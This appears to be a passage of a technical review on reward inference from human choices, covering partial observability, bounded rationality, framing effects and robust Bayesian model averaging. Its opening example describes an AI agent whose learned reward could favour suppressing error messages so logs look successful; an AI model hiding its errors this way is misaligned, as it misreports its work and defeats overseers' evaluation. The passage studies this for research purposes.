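Lang and colleagues assume that the observer has unlimited comparisons and knows both the formula and the evaluator's beliefs exactly. The comparisons then determine every difference between two values of Ḡ, but they depend on G only through these values, which are averages of G under the evaluator's beliefs. The observer therefore can't rule out the sum of G and any function whose average is zero under those beliefs after every observation, as long as the new totals still come from rewards for individual states. Apart from an added constant, these sums make up the whole identified set.

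In one example, an AI agent installs software and an evaluator reads the log. The agent can suppress error messages, but if the installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not it did. Suppose the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely and values what they see at 5. Success could be worth 5 in both cases, or 100 with the messages suppressed and −90 without, since the average is 5 either way. Under the second reward function, the agent should hide its errors whenever it can, and comparisons between logs would provide no evidence against this reward function. Unlike potential shaping, which doesn't change the best policy, this ambiguity affects what the agent should do.

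Hidden events don't always cause this problem. In another example, the log shows nothing either because the agent installed a package successfully or because it skipped the installation. The evaluator cannot tell which happened, but the comparisons still determine G up to a constant, because no set of rewards for individual states could produce the only other change in the totals that would leave the comparisons the same. Lang and colleagues also prove that, in this case, small errors about the evaluator's beliefs lead only to small errors about G.

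They tested the correction on four versions of these examples with a simulated evaluator. Accounting for the evaluator's limited view led to the best policy in three versions, while ordinary training led to it in none. Some ambiguity remained in the version that failed and in one of the three that succeeded. They attributed that success to luck.

Nobody forms a probability for every possible sequence of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes the evaluator's beliefs by *features*, such as whether a program works or whether it is tidy. The evaluator's score for an observation is the sum of the features they believe to be present, each multiplied by its worth to them. Suppose an evaluator assumes that every tidy program works and every untidy one is broken. If they give a tidy program a score of 10, the observer learns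 that the two features are worth 10 together, but not how much each is worth. Working could be worth 10 and tidiness 0, for example, or the other way round. The observer can find out by showing the evaluator a tidy program that visibly crashes. If the evaluator gives it a score of 1, tidiness is worth 1 and working is worth 9.

Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if adding and subtracting the feature combinations that the evaluator believes in, across all observations, can produce every combination that can actually occur. The evaluator can be wrong about nearly every program, as long as the observer knows what they believed. Restricting which rewards are possible can also remove the ambiguity. Knowing the evaluator's beliefs is the difficult part. Lang and Forré point out that one can describe any evaluator with a single feature, "goodness", but the observer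 would already have to know how good everything is to use that description.

### When choices contradict one another

Economists who assess policies often need only a ranking of the options, not a numerical value for each, but people's choices may not fit any ranking. In an example from *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (Akgün and Gerasimou, 2026), someone picks x over y, y over z, and z over x, and picks x when all three are on offer. The first three choices form a cycle, so no ranking explains them.

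Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2009 to keep whatever such choices do not contradict. In their *unambiguous choice relation*, x is better than y if the person never picks y when x is available. In the example, x is better than y, and y is better than z. The relation does not rank x and z, because the person picks z when only those two are available and x when y is available too. The relation can never form a cycle. If it did, a person choosing from a menu of all the options in the cycle would have to pick one that she never picks when another option on that menu is available, which is impossible.

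Bernheim and Rangel assume nothing about what goes on in the person's head. The observer only has to decide which choices count, and may leave out those the person made under a misunderstanding. The identified set contains every ranking, complete or partial, that agrees with the unambiguous comparisons. New choices can overturn a comparison but never restore it, so the observer may conclude less from more data. Noise is also a serious problem, because a person who picks A 73% of the time picks B on the other occasions, so neither option is unambiguously better.

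In their 2012 model of *revealed attention*, Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay assume that a person has one stable ranking but considers only some of the available options. They also assume that removing an option she hasn't noticed doesn't change which others she notices. So if removing an option she didn't pick changes her choice, she must have noticed that option and preferred the one she picked. In the example, she picks x from all three options but switches to z once y is removed, so she must have noticed y and ranked it below x. Akgün and Gerasimou count 11 combinations of a ranking and a pattern of attention that fit the four choices. These combinations contain three rankings, all with x above y, and with z at the top, in the middle or at the bottom.

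A later version of the model, meant for people overwhelmed by long menus, assumes instead that a person who notices an option on a long menu also notices it on a shorter one. Since she noticed x among three options, she also noticed it beside z, yet she picked z. So z is better than x. But y could rank anywhere, even above x, because she may not have noticed y either time she picked x over it. The fact that she never picks y when x is there is good evidence that x is better only if she noticed y. An observer who thinks that either assumption about attention might be true cannot rank any two of the three options.

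Akgün and Gerasimou also fitted such models to choices from experiments. Most participants' choices fitted an ordinary ranking. For many of the others, thousands of combinations fitted perfectly when there were four options, and hundreds of thousands when there were five. Akgün and Gerasimou keep only the combinations closest to full rationality, in which the person notices as much as possible. This is a sensible default, but the discarded combinations fitted the choices just as well.

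Sometimes the observer knows what makes people's choices change. Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, consider decisions that depend on how the options are presented. Suppose 90% of employees join a pension scheme when the employer enrols them automatically, and 60% of a similar group join when they have to sign up. Goldin and Reck assume that the presentation doesn't affect which option is better for a person, that it never pushes anyone away from the option it favours, and that anyone who would choose the same option under both presentations prefers that option. Then 60% of employees would join under both presentations and so want to join, while 10% would stay out under both and so don't. The remaining 30% do whatever the presentation favours, so their choices don't reveal what they want, and the total share who want to join could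 be anywhere from 60% to 90%.

Among the employees whose choices don't depend on the presentation, 60 out of 70, or 86%, want to join. Reporting 86% for everyone would assume that the other 30% have similar preferences, just as a survey might assume that people who ignore it resemble those who answer. The assumption is no safer here, since people who follow the default may do so because they have no strong preference either way.

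The same reasoning can help with a single person who chooses many times. Say she picks A 88% of the time when a form has A already ticked, and 62% when B is ticked. The log-odds of picking A are about 2 and 0.5. If β is 1 and ticking an option never makes her less likely to choose it, A's reward exceeds B's by between 0.5 and 2. The observer still doesn't know how strongly the ticks influence her, but can conclude that A is better for her, which model S did not allow.

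### From the strongest assumption to the weakest

The order below is partly a matter of judgement, because these assumptions can't all be ranked by strength. Many of them concern different things, so one may not imply another in either direction. For example, assuming a bounded default and normal attention limits the size of Δ but can leave its direction open, while assuming unknown attention and no default determines the direction of Δ but doesn't limit its size.

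| Assumption about the person | Example | What the choices leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational, β known, no later consequences | Picks A 73% of the time | Nothing: Δ is 1 |
| Boltzmann-rational, β constant but unknown | Picks A 73% of the time | The scale of the rewards |
| Boltzmann-rational about known but incomplete beliefs | Cannot tell two outcomes apart | How the average value divides between the two |
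| Presentation never pushes people away from the option it favours | 90% join by default, 60% by signing up | What the 30% who follow the presentation want |
| Normal attention, default between −2 and 2 | Picks A 73% of the time | Any Δ from −1 to 3 |
| Unknown attention, no default | Picks A 73% of the time | Any positive Δ |
| Stable ranking, and unnoticed options have no influence | Picks x, y, z in a circle, and x from all three | Where z ranks |
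| Choices count only where they never conflict | The same four choices | Whether x is better than z |
| Unknown attention, unknown default | Any choice frequencies strictly between 0 and 100% | Every reward function |
| None | Any policy | Every reward function, and every behavioural model that can produce the policy |

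## How does Bayesian averaging combine a model that fixes the reward with one that only bounds it?

Bayesian model averaging needs a posterior for the reward under each behavioural model. For the person who picks A over B 73% of the time, model P's posterior narrows around a reward difference Δ of 1, while model S, with its default η between −2 and 2, only limits Δ to between −1 and 3. The observer therefore has to decide what to enter for S. Choosing one probability distribution over that range gives a single answer, but the answer then depends on a guess that observing more of the person's choices cannot correct. The observer can avoid the guess by keeping every distribution over the range, which gives a range of answers.

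### The part of the prior that choices cannot change

Let ℓ be the log-odds of picking A, which equal Δ + η under S. The observer's prior over Δ and η consists of a belief about ℓ and, for each possible ℓ, a belief about how much of it comes from the reward and how much from the default. Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, call a belief of the second kind *unrevisable*. Applied to A and B, their formula for the posterior shows why:

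p(Δ | data) = ∫ p(Δ | ℓ) · p(ℓ | data) dℓ.

The data affect only the belief about ℓ. Any two pairs of Δ and η with the same sum give the same probability to every possible record of choices, so observing choices never changes the pairs' relative probability. The belief p(Δ | ℓ) therefore stays the same no matter how many choices are observed.

Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, describes this as a drawback of using Bayesian methods on a model that the data do not identify. The observer can always calculate a posterior if the prior is proper, but for some quantities the posterior will be identical to the prior. Suppose the observer considers every default between −2 and 2 equally likely, whatever ℓ turns out to be. Then η is one of those quantities. Once the observer knows that ℓ is 1, the posterior spreads Δ evenly from −1 to 3, and further observations do not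 change it. In a point-identified model, the width of the posterior shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. *On Bayesian Oracle Properties* (2015), which applies ordinary model averaging to partially identified problems, notes that in these problems the width typically does not shrink.

Intervals from such a posterior can be misleading. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, proved that in large samples, the Bayesian highest-posterior-density interval leaves out part of the estimated identified set. A frequentist confidence set, designed to contain the truth in a stated share of repeated samples, extends slightly beyond the estimated identified set. With the even prior on η, the central 90% interval for Δ runs from −0.8 to 2.8. If the true default is 1.9, Δ is −0.9, and the interval would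 miss this value in practically every repetition of a study with 10,000 choices.

### False precision in the ordinary average

In ordinary averaging, the observer gives S a single prior and mixes its posterior with P's, with weight w on P. With the even prior on η, the mean of Δ is 1 under both models, so the averaged mean is 1 for any w, even if the observer is almost certain that P is false. The probability that A is better for the person is 1 under P and 0.75 under S, so at w = 0.5 the average is 0.875. This fairly high probability depends on the prior given to S. If the observer were sure that the default is above 1, Δ would be negative under S, and S would add nothing to the average.

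Whether a prior is even depends on how one describes the default, so an even prior doesn't simply express ignorance. Since η adds to the log-odds, it multiplies the odds by exp(η), which lies between 0.14 and 7.4. One could treat every value of η as equally likely, or just as well treat every multiplier in that range as equally likely. For a person who picks A 73% of the time, the table compares these two priors with a third that peaks at η = 0 and falls linearly to zero at −2 and 2.

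| Prior belief about the default | Mean of Δ under S | Chance that A is better under S | Averaged mean at w = 0.5 | Averaged chance at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even over η | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Peaked at η = 0 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Even over the odds multiplier | −0.07 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Every prior between −2 and 2 | −1 to 3 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 |

Under S, B becomes more likely than A to be better if the prior is spread evenly over a different scale. The observer could not learn which row to use from any number of choices between A and B.

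Ordinary averaging is still well justified when the prior reflects real knowledge. An experiment that randomly varied the position of the options for thousands of people would show how strongly defaults usually affect choices, and ignoring that result would waste information. If an observer really holds a given prior, the estimate based on it has the lowest expected loss. Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, studies this kind of averaging for assumptions that are reasonable but open to doubt, using a prior that gives the assumption some probability of holding. He found very little earlier work that averaged fully and partially identified models together. Averaging is harder to justify when the observer has no such knowledge and picks a prior because the calculation requires one.

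### Keeping every prior within the identified set

Giacomini and colleagues avoid that choice by keeping one posterior for P and many for S. For S, the observer specifies a prior only for ℓ, combines it with every belief within the identified set about how ℓ divides between reward and default, and applies Bayes' rule to each combination. Averaging P's posterior with each of S's posteriors, using the same weights each time, gives a set of averaged posteriors. Giacomini and colleagues developed this method, *multiple-prior averaging*, for causal questions in economics. Extending it to rewards means replacing the causal effect with the reward difference, and the statistics that economic data reveal with the choice probabilities.

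The set of posteriors is infinite, but a few numbers summarise it. Let L and U be the lower and upper ends of the identified set under S, which here are ℓ − 2 and ℓ + 2. The mean of Δ can be anything between

w · E(Δ | P, data) + (1 − w) · E(L | S, data)

and

w · E(Δ | P, data) + (1 − w) · E(U | S, data).

In large samples, P fixes Δ at 1, while S only bounds it between −1 and 3. With weight w on P, the mean of Δ therefore ranges from 2w − 1 to 3 − 2w, depending on the prior. The lower end comes from a prior that always puts Δ at the bottom of S's range, and the upper end from one that always puts it at the top.

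For any statement about the reward, such as "Δ is positive", let H be the set of values of Δ that make it true. The *lower probability* of the statement is the smallest that any of the averaged posteriors gives it:

w · Pr(Δ is in H | P, data) + (1 − w) · Pr(all of L to U is in H | S, data).

The *upper probability* is the largest:

w · Pr(Δ is in H | P, data) + (1 − w) · Pr(some of L to U is in H | S, data).

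Giacomini and Kitagawa explain the reasoning behind both bounds. The probability that Δ lies in H is lowest under a prior that places Δ outside H whenever the identified set extends outside H, so the lower bound is the probability that the whole set lies inside H. The probability is highest under a prior that places Δ inside H whenever any part of the set lies there.

If a person picks A 73% of the time, the range under S includes both positive and negative values. Model S therefore adds nothing to the lower probability that A is better, so the lower probability is w and the upper probability is 1.

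| Weight w on P | Mean of Δ, every prior | Chance that A is better, every prior | Chance that A is better, even prior on η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 3 | 0 to 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 to 2.5 | 0.25 to 1 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.88 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These are posterior weights. P and S can each produce any choice frequency, so if the observer uses the same prior for ℓ in both models, the choices don't favour either model and the posterior weights equal the prior weights.

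Model S contributes more when the choices are lopsided. Suppose the person picked A 90 times out of 100. The posterior for ℓ is then roughly a bell curve with mean 2.2 and standard deviation 0.33. The whole range under S lies above zero when ℓ is above 2, which has a probability of about 0.72. Under S, then, A has about that probability of being better even with the prior least favourable to it, and at w = 0.5 the averaged probability that A is better is at least 0.86. The remaining doubt under S comes from the small sample, and more choices would remove it if the person really does pick A 90% of the time.

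### How to compute it

Practical problems are rarely as simple as A and B, so Giacomini and colleagues give a sampling algorithm. It first picks a model at random, with probabilities equal to the posterior weights. If it picks P, it draws a value of Δ from P's posterior. If it picks S, it draws a value of ℓ from S's posterior and computes the identified set for that value. Repeating this many times produces a collection of points and intervals.

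With weights of 0.6 on P and 0.4 on S, about 6,000 of 10,000 draws are points close to 1, and about 4,000 are intervals from roughly −1 to 3. If each point is treated as an interval of zero width, the lower ends average 0.2 and the upper ends average 1.8, so the possible means range from 0.2 to 1.8. The lower probability that A is better is the share of draws that lie entirely above zero, which is 0.6. The upper probability is the share that lie at least partly above zero, which is 1.

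The same draws also give an interval estimate. A *robust credible region* with 90% credibility is an interval that has a probability of at least 90% under every posterior in the set, and the observer finds the shortest such region by taking the narrowest interval that contains 90% of the draws. For S alone, this resembles methods that other Bayesian econometricians had already proposed. Kline and Tamer's *Bayesian inference in partially identified models* (2016) makes inferences about the identified set itself, and gives the example of asking whether the data are consistent with a utility function that has a certain property. *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* takes a credible set for the choice probabilities and collects every value that any of them allows. With 73 picks of A out of 100, a 95% interval for ℓ is about 0.56 to 1.44, so the collected range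 for Δ is −1.44 to 3.44. In large samples, a range built this way contains the true identified set at least as often as its stated credibility.

Models P and S each have their own identified set, so there is no longer a single one to learn about. The averaged posteriors still make sense, because each is what some observer with a definite prior would believe.

### What the averaged numbers mean

Δ can lie outside the range of means. At w = 0.6, the range is 0.2 to 1.8, but if S is correct and the default is 2, Δ is −1. For any w above zero, the range excludes some values that S allows. A range of means above zero therefore does not establish that A is better for the person. At w = 0.51, every averaged posterior has a positive mean, but some give A only a 51% chance of being better. Whether a positive mean justifies choosing A for someone depends on the decision rule.

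The robust credible region is more conservative, but it can change abruptly. At w = 0.89 with a large sample, the 90% region covers nearly everything from −1 to 3, because P has less than 90% of the probability. At w = 0.91 it shrinks to a narrow interval around 1. Giacomini and colleagues warn in their 2020 draft that the region tightens once the credibility level falls below the weight on the single-posterior model. Two observers who nearly agree about the weight could therefore publish very different intervals, even though their ranges of means would be almost the same.

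The identified set may also have gaps. For example, an observer might allow only two explanations: the person plans sensibly, so the reward difference Δ is 1, or plans backwards, so Δ is −1. Mixtures of the two can have any mean from −1 to 1, including 0, although neither explanation allows Δ to be 0. Giacomini and Kitagawa prove that, for sets with gaps, the range of means converges to the identified set with its gaps filled in. The lower and upper probabilities do not fill in the gaps.

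Averaging the means also requires both models to measure reward in the same unit. Giacomini and colleagues assume that the quantity of interest has the same interpretation in every model. P and S meet this assumption because both set β to 1. If S left β open, a reward difference of 1 under S might not be comparable to one under P, and averaging the two models' means would give a number with no clear meaning. The probability that A is better would still make sense, since it depends only on the sign of Δ.

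All these formulas apply to one number at a time, but a reward function may cover thousands of outcomes. Giacomini and Kitagawa think computing and displaying results for several numbers together is possible but difficult. An observer can instead apply the method to the one quantity that matters for a decision, such as the difference in value between two policies. But ranges computed separately do not show which combinations of values are possible. If the top option on a menu has the same advantage in every comparison, a large default effect in one implies a large default effect in the others, and the extremes of the separate ranges may never occur together.

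### Between one prior and every prior

Keeping every prior means including that of an observer who is sure that the default is exactly 2, which few people believe. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019), in *Estimation under Ambiguity*, argue that a single prior and complete ambiguity are both often poor descriptions of what a researcher knows. They start from a benchmark prior and keep only the priors close to it, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. With the even prior on η as the benchmark and a maximum divergence of 0.15, the mean of Δ under S alone ranges from about 0.4 to 1.6, so it is positive even without P. The observer now has to justify the choice of 0.15, and choices between A and B cannot help with that either. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026), which is about decisions made with such sets of priors,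 uses the term "full ambiguity set" only for the class that admits every distribution within each identified set.

The method of Giacomini and colleagues also allows the average to include a separate model with a single prior for the default, alongside S. Suppose that earlier experiments suggest an even spread of defaults between −2 and 2, but the observer isn't sure that the results apply to this person. The observer might give P a weight of 0.4, the model based on the experiments 0.3, and S 0.3. The mean of Δ then ranges from 0.4 to 1.6, and the chance that A is better is at least 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.75, or about 0.63. If the model based on the experiments were left out and its weight added to S, the mean would range from −0.2 to 2.2 and the chance would be at least 0.4. The experimental evidence supports the tighter bounds, provided that 0.3 is a fair weight for the model based on it.

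Giacomini and Kitagawa do not claim that multiple priors are always the right choice. They recommend reporting the single-prior result as well, together with a measure of how much the prior contributes:

1 − (width of the single-prior credible region) / (width of the robust credible region).

With a large sample and S as the only model, the robust region is 4 units wide. The 90% interval from the even prior on η is 3.6 wide, so the prior accounts for a 10% reduction. The interval from the prior that peaks at 0 is 2.7 wide, a reduction of 32%. This apparent gain in precision comes from assuming that small defaults are more common than large ones.

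### Contaminating the strong assumption

The average can also serve as a test of how fragile P's conclusion is. The statisticians Peter Huber, in 1973, and James Berger and Mark Berliner, in 1986, studied observers who trust a prior π₀ but admit that it may be somewhat wrong. They describe such an observer by an *ε-contaminated class*, which contains every prior of the form

π = (1 − ε) · π₀ + ε · q,

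where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1 and q can be any prior from a chosen set. Giacomini and colleagues show that when the two models describe the data in the same terms, multiple-prior averaging is an example of this. In the case of A and B, π₀ is the prior of model P, which sets η to 0. The amount of contamination ε is 1 − w, the weight on S. The contaminating prior q can be any prior that keeps η between −2 and 2 and agrees with the shared prior about ℓ.

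Ordinary averaging corresponds to a *spike-and-slab prior*, which places probability w exactly at η = 0 and spreads the rest over other values in one particular way. Multiple-prior averaging keeps probability w at η = 0 but considers every way of spreading the rest. Berger and Berliner also discuss selecting the prior that makes the data most probable, but the observer cannot use that method here because all the priors in this class make the observed choices equally probable.

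S contains P as a special case, so the remaining weight can also all go at η = 0. The set of averaged beliefs therefore includes complete certainty in P. This means w is the lowest probability that anyone with beliefs in the set gives to the assumption of no default, and the greatest doubt is 1 − w.

### How much weight a conclusion needs

An observer may find it hard to choose w but easy to judge whether w is above some threshold. The *breakdown weight* of a conclusion is the smallest prior weight on the strong assumption at which the conclusion still holds. Suppose that the strong model gives a positive estimate m, that the weaker model's range extends down to a negative number L, and that the data don't change the weights. The range of means stays above zero when

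w > −L / (m − L).

For A and B, m is 1 and L is −1, so the breakdown weight is 0.5. Someone who thinks P is more likely than not can therefore conclude that the mean of Δ is positive without choosing an exact probability for P.

The breakdown weight depends on the weaker model as much as on the strong one. If the default can be anything from −k to k, the range under S extends down to 1 − k. For k above 1, the breakdown weight is then 1 − 1/k, for example 0.75 when k is 4 and 0.9 when k is 10. If the observer can't bound the default, as in the model with unknown attention and an unknown default, any positive weight on S makes the range of means infinite, so averaging doesn't help bound the mean. But the lower probability that A is better is still w, however large k is.

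We can draw some conclusions about what people want without fully trusting the strong assumption. In the pension example, if employees who follow the presentation have the same preferences as the rest, 86% of employees want to join. Without that assumption, the share could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. The conclusion that a majority want to join has a breakdown weight of zero, because it holds even at 60%. The conclusion that at least three quarters want to join has a breakdown weight of about 0.58.

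Giacomini and colleagues calculate breakdown weights for a long-running dispute in economics over whether output falls after an unexpected rise in interest rates. They use quarterly US data from 1965 to 2005 on interest rates, output growth and inflation. Their strong model assumes that neither output nor inflation reacts in the quarter when rates rise, and this determines the effect on output. A weaker model drops the assumption about inflation, and a still weaker one restricts only the direction in which inflation and interest rates move in the first two quarters.

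Ten quarters after the rise, the strong model's estimate of the cumulative response of output is −0.68. In the model that drops the assumption about inflation, the mean can lie between −0.83 and 0.27. Averaging the two models with equal weights gives a mean between −0.76 and −0.21, which suggests that output falls. But the probability of a fall may be as low as 0.62, and the 90% robust credible region extends from −1.44 to 0.76. The average has a definite sign but leaves considerable doubt, as it does for A and B when the weight is slightly above 0.5.

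For the response three quarters after the rise, the breakdown weight for the conclusion that output falls is 0.28 when the alternative drops only the assumption about inflation, and 0.83 when the alternative is the looser model. The second figure includes a small change in the weights caused by the data. A reader who gives the strong assumption even odds would therefore accept the conclusion in the first case and reject it in the second. It would be misleading to quote 0.28 as the credibility the assumption needs without naming the alternative.

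These thresholds are also less exact than two decimal places suggest. In the 2020 draft, they were 0.05 and 0.76. Both versions use the same kind of data over the same years, but the published version states the remaining restriction in the weaker model differently. Its estimates under the strong model also differ, with −0.68 after ten quarters compared with −1.09 in the draft. The draft also reports the weights needed for the whole 90% robust credible region to lie below zero, which are much higher, at 0.44 and 0.87. For A and B with a large sample, the corresponding weight is 0.9, compared with 0.5 for the mean.

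A critic could object that the method treats similar kinds of ignorance differently. The observer refuses to put a single distribution on η because no choice could correct it, yet gives P an exact weight that no choice between A and B could correct either. Giacomini and colleagues acknowledge this asymmetry. The observer could instead say only that the weight lies between 0.4 and 0.7. The mean of Δ would then range from −0.2 to 2.2, and the chance that A is better would be at least 0.4. These are the same bounds as with a weight of exactly 0.4, because the lowest weight allowed for P determines them. If the observer allowed every weight from 0 to 1, the mean would again range from −1 to 3, as it does under S alone.

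## Can choice data show which model deserves more weight?

The observer's initial weights on models P and S have not changed, because both models can produce any frequency of picking A over B. Other behavioural models rule out some patterns of choice, and in those cases observing choices can change the weights.

### When the weights move

Suppose that several models describe the same choices. Let Φ_M be the set of choice probabilities that model M can produce. The observer starts with one prior over all possible choice probabilities, then adapts it to each model by cutting away what the model rules out and rescaling the rest. Giacomini and colleagues prove that the posterior weight on M is then proportional to its prior weight multiplied by

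O_M = (posterior probability of Φ_M) / (prior probability of Φ_M),

where both probabilities come from the uncut prior. The division reflects the rescaling. A model that allows few choice probabilities concentrates its prior on them, so it gives a higher probability to the data if the truth is among them.

Models are *indistinguishable* if they can all produce the same choice probabilities. Each ratio is then 1, so the weights stay the same whatever the person chooses. P and S are indistinguishable, and so are the commuter who plans sensibly and his double who hates arriving early and plans backwards.

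As choices accumulate, a model's ratio falls to zero if it cannot produce the person's true choice probabilities and some other model can. The model then loses all its weight, however much it started with. If a model can produce those probabilities, the posterior probability of Φ_M approaches 1, so its ratio approaches 1 divided by the prior probability of Φ_M. Among these models, the ones that allow fewer choice patterns therefore gain weight.

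Suppose a person answers two questions many times, each offering the same item at two prices. A strict model implies that she picks the cheaper one more than half of the time in both questions, while a loose model allows any frequencies. If the observer's prior treats all pairs of frequencies as equally likely, the strict model covers a quarter of it. When her choices agree with the strict model, its ratio approaches 4, while the loose model's ratio is 1. Equal prior weights therefore approach 0.8 for the strict model and 0.2 for the loose one.

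If she picks the cheaper item 8 times out of 10 in both questions, the strict model's weight is already 0.79, and no further data can raise it above 0.8. If she instead picks the cheaper item only 2 times out of 10 in one of the questions, the weight drops to 0.11. With 20 out of 100 in that question and 80 out of 100 in the other, it drops to about one in a billion. The loose model can produce everything that the strict one can, so choices can refute only the strict model.

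### How large the gain is

Psychologists use the same rule to test theories of decision-making. Heck and Davis-Stober (2018), in *Multinomial Models with Linear Inequality Constraints*, describe a theory as a set of inequalities that choice probabilities must satisfy. They compare it with an unrestricted model using the *Bayes factor*, the number by which the data multiply the odds between two models. They estimate this factor by sampling from the unrestricted model's posterior and prior, then dividing the share of posterior samples that satisfy the inequalities by the share of prior samples that do. In one of their examples, three probabilities must rise in order and all stay below one half. Only 1/48 of the possible combinations satisfy this, so the data can multiply the odds in favour of the theory by at most 48.

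The possible gain depends on how the observer explains noise. Heck and Davis-Stober consider a theory that allows three patterns of choice across two questions: A in both, A only in the first, or A only in the second. If the person has one stable pattern and makes errors less than 20% of the time, the theory covers 12% of the possible choice probabilities and can gain a factor of about 8. If she makes no errors but her preferences fluctuate between the three patterns, the theory covers half of them and can gain only a factor of 2.

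The possible gain also depends on the prior over choice probabilities. Suppose the observer gives each question's log-odds a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, instead of treating all frequencies as equally likely. The version with errors below 20% then covers only about 2% of the prior, and its possible gain rises to nearly 50. More data would not reduce this dependence.

For the same reason, weight can shift even between P and S if the observer gives them different priors for the log-odds. In large samples, the ratio of the weights is multiplied by the ratio of the two prior densities at the true log-odds. Suppose both models give Δ a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and S adds a default with a uniform prior between −2 and 2. If the person picks A 95% of the time, which means log-odds of about 3, P's weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.1. If the standard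 deviation of Δ were 3, P's weight would stay at 0.5. The fall to 0.1 therefore depends on the observer's belief that large reward differences are rare, which the observer cannot test with choices between A and B.

### Restrictive about choices, not about rewards

The preference for restrictive models does not by itself favour strong assumptions about rationality. As Giacomini and colleagues stress in their 2020 draft, it depends on how many patterns in the data a model allows, regardless of how narrowly the model bounds the quantity of interest. P determines the reward exactly and S leaves a range four units wide, but P gains no weight over S because it allows just as many choice frequencies.

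A model with a weaker assumption about rewards can even gain weight relative to one with a stronger assumption. In the pension example, Goldin and Reck's assumptions leave the share of employees who want to join anywhere between 60% and 90%, but rule out that automatic enrolment lowers the number who join. If all pairs of joining rates with and without automatic enrolment are equally likely beforehand, this excludes half of them. A rival model might assume that employees' choices reveal exactly what they want when they have to sign up, while automatic enrolment may affect their choices in any way. This model puts the share at exactly 60%, the proportion who joined when they had to sign up, and excludes no pairs. With equal prior weights and many employees, Goldin and Reck's model ends up with a weight of two thirds.

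The same happened in the study of interest rates, where Giacomini and colleagues averaged their strong model with the looser one, which restricts only the direction in which inflation and interest rates move. The data raised the looser model's weight from 0.50 to 0.55 because its restrictions rule out some patterns in the data, while the strong model's assumptions rule out none. Yet ten quarters after the rise in rates, the looser model allows mean effects on output from −3.03 to 3.08.

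These results require a careful reading of the term "correctly specified". Giacomini and colleagues assume that at least one model is correctly specified, and prove that misspecified models lose their weight in large samples. But in their proof, a model is correctly specified if it can produce the true distribution of the data. For a person whose default is 2 and who picks A 73% of the time, P meets this condition, although B is better for her and P implies the opposite. The proof therefore gives no protection against a model that predicts choices correctly and reads the wrong reward from them. (It also leaves open what the weights are worth when no model can produce the choices.)

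### Testing for a single reward scale

With three or more options, Boltzmann rationality has a testable implication. Suppose each option has a fixed reward and β is constant. The log-odds of A over B are then β times r(A) − r(B), and likewise for the other pairs. Adding the log-odds around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A gives

β·(r(A) − r(B)) + β·(r(B) − r(C)) + β·(r(C) − r(A)) = 0.

Under this model, if a person picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, she must pick A over C 88% of the time. If she picks A over C only 73% of the time, no reward function fits her choices, even though they consistently rank A above B and B above C.

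Xing also proves the converse, that if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle, some set of rewards fits all the comparisons. The proof gives one option a reward of 0 and calculates every other option's reward by adding the log-odds along a chain of comparisons leading to it. Because the sums around cycles are zero, every chain to an option gives the same reward. With only one pair of options there is no cycle to check, so choices between A and B alone can never be evidence against fixed rewards. Three options compared in all pairs provide one independent check, and ten provide 36.

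Xing applied the test to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two language models' answers. Dropping ties and pairs with few votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Cyclic patterns that no set of scores could produce made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average, and a share as large as 4.2% less than 1% of the time. The misfit is small, and it weakens when ties count as half a win for each side. The result also doesn't show that any individual voter lacks a consistent reward, because the votes come from many people and many prompts.

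Pooling can also make inconsistent choices look consistent. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five language models which of two moral violations was worse, using 12 sets of comparisons between seven kinds of violation. They tested whether the choices could come from a mixture of consistent rankings, and only 13 of the 60 combinations of language model and set passed. When they averaged each language model's choice probabilities over its 12 sets, four of the five passed, including Gemini, which had failed on every set. An observer who weighted behavioural models using the pooled choices would have given credit for consistency that the choices within individual sets mostly lacked.

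Statisticians have developed other formal tests for this kind of consistency. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) constructs a test of whether a set of comparisons fits the Bradley–Terry model. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) develops a test mainly for comparisons with a numerical result, such as the margin of victory in a game, and finds persistent cycles among American basketball teams.

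A failed test does not show what went wrong. In one of Xing's examples, the rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0 and there are no defaults, but the person pays much more attention when comparing B with C. Suppose the log-odds are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C, and 2 for B over C. The person picks the better option more often in every pair, but the test fails because the sum around the cycle is 2. If the observer still fits the Bradley–Terry model, with equal numbers of each comparison, the estimated rewards are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, which puts B above A. The failed test at least gives the observer a reason not to trust that ranking.

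### A wrong model that passes

Some biases pass the test perfectly. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 1, 0.5 and 0, and β is 1. The screen highlights C, which adds 2 to the log-odds of picking C over either A or B.

| Comparison | Log-odds from reward alone | Log-odds with salience | Share of picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| B over C | 0.5 | −1.5 | 18% |
| C over A | −1 | 1 | 73% |

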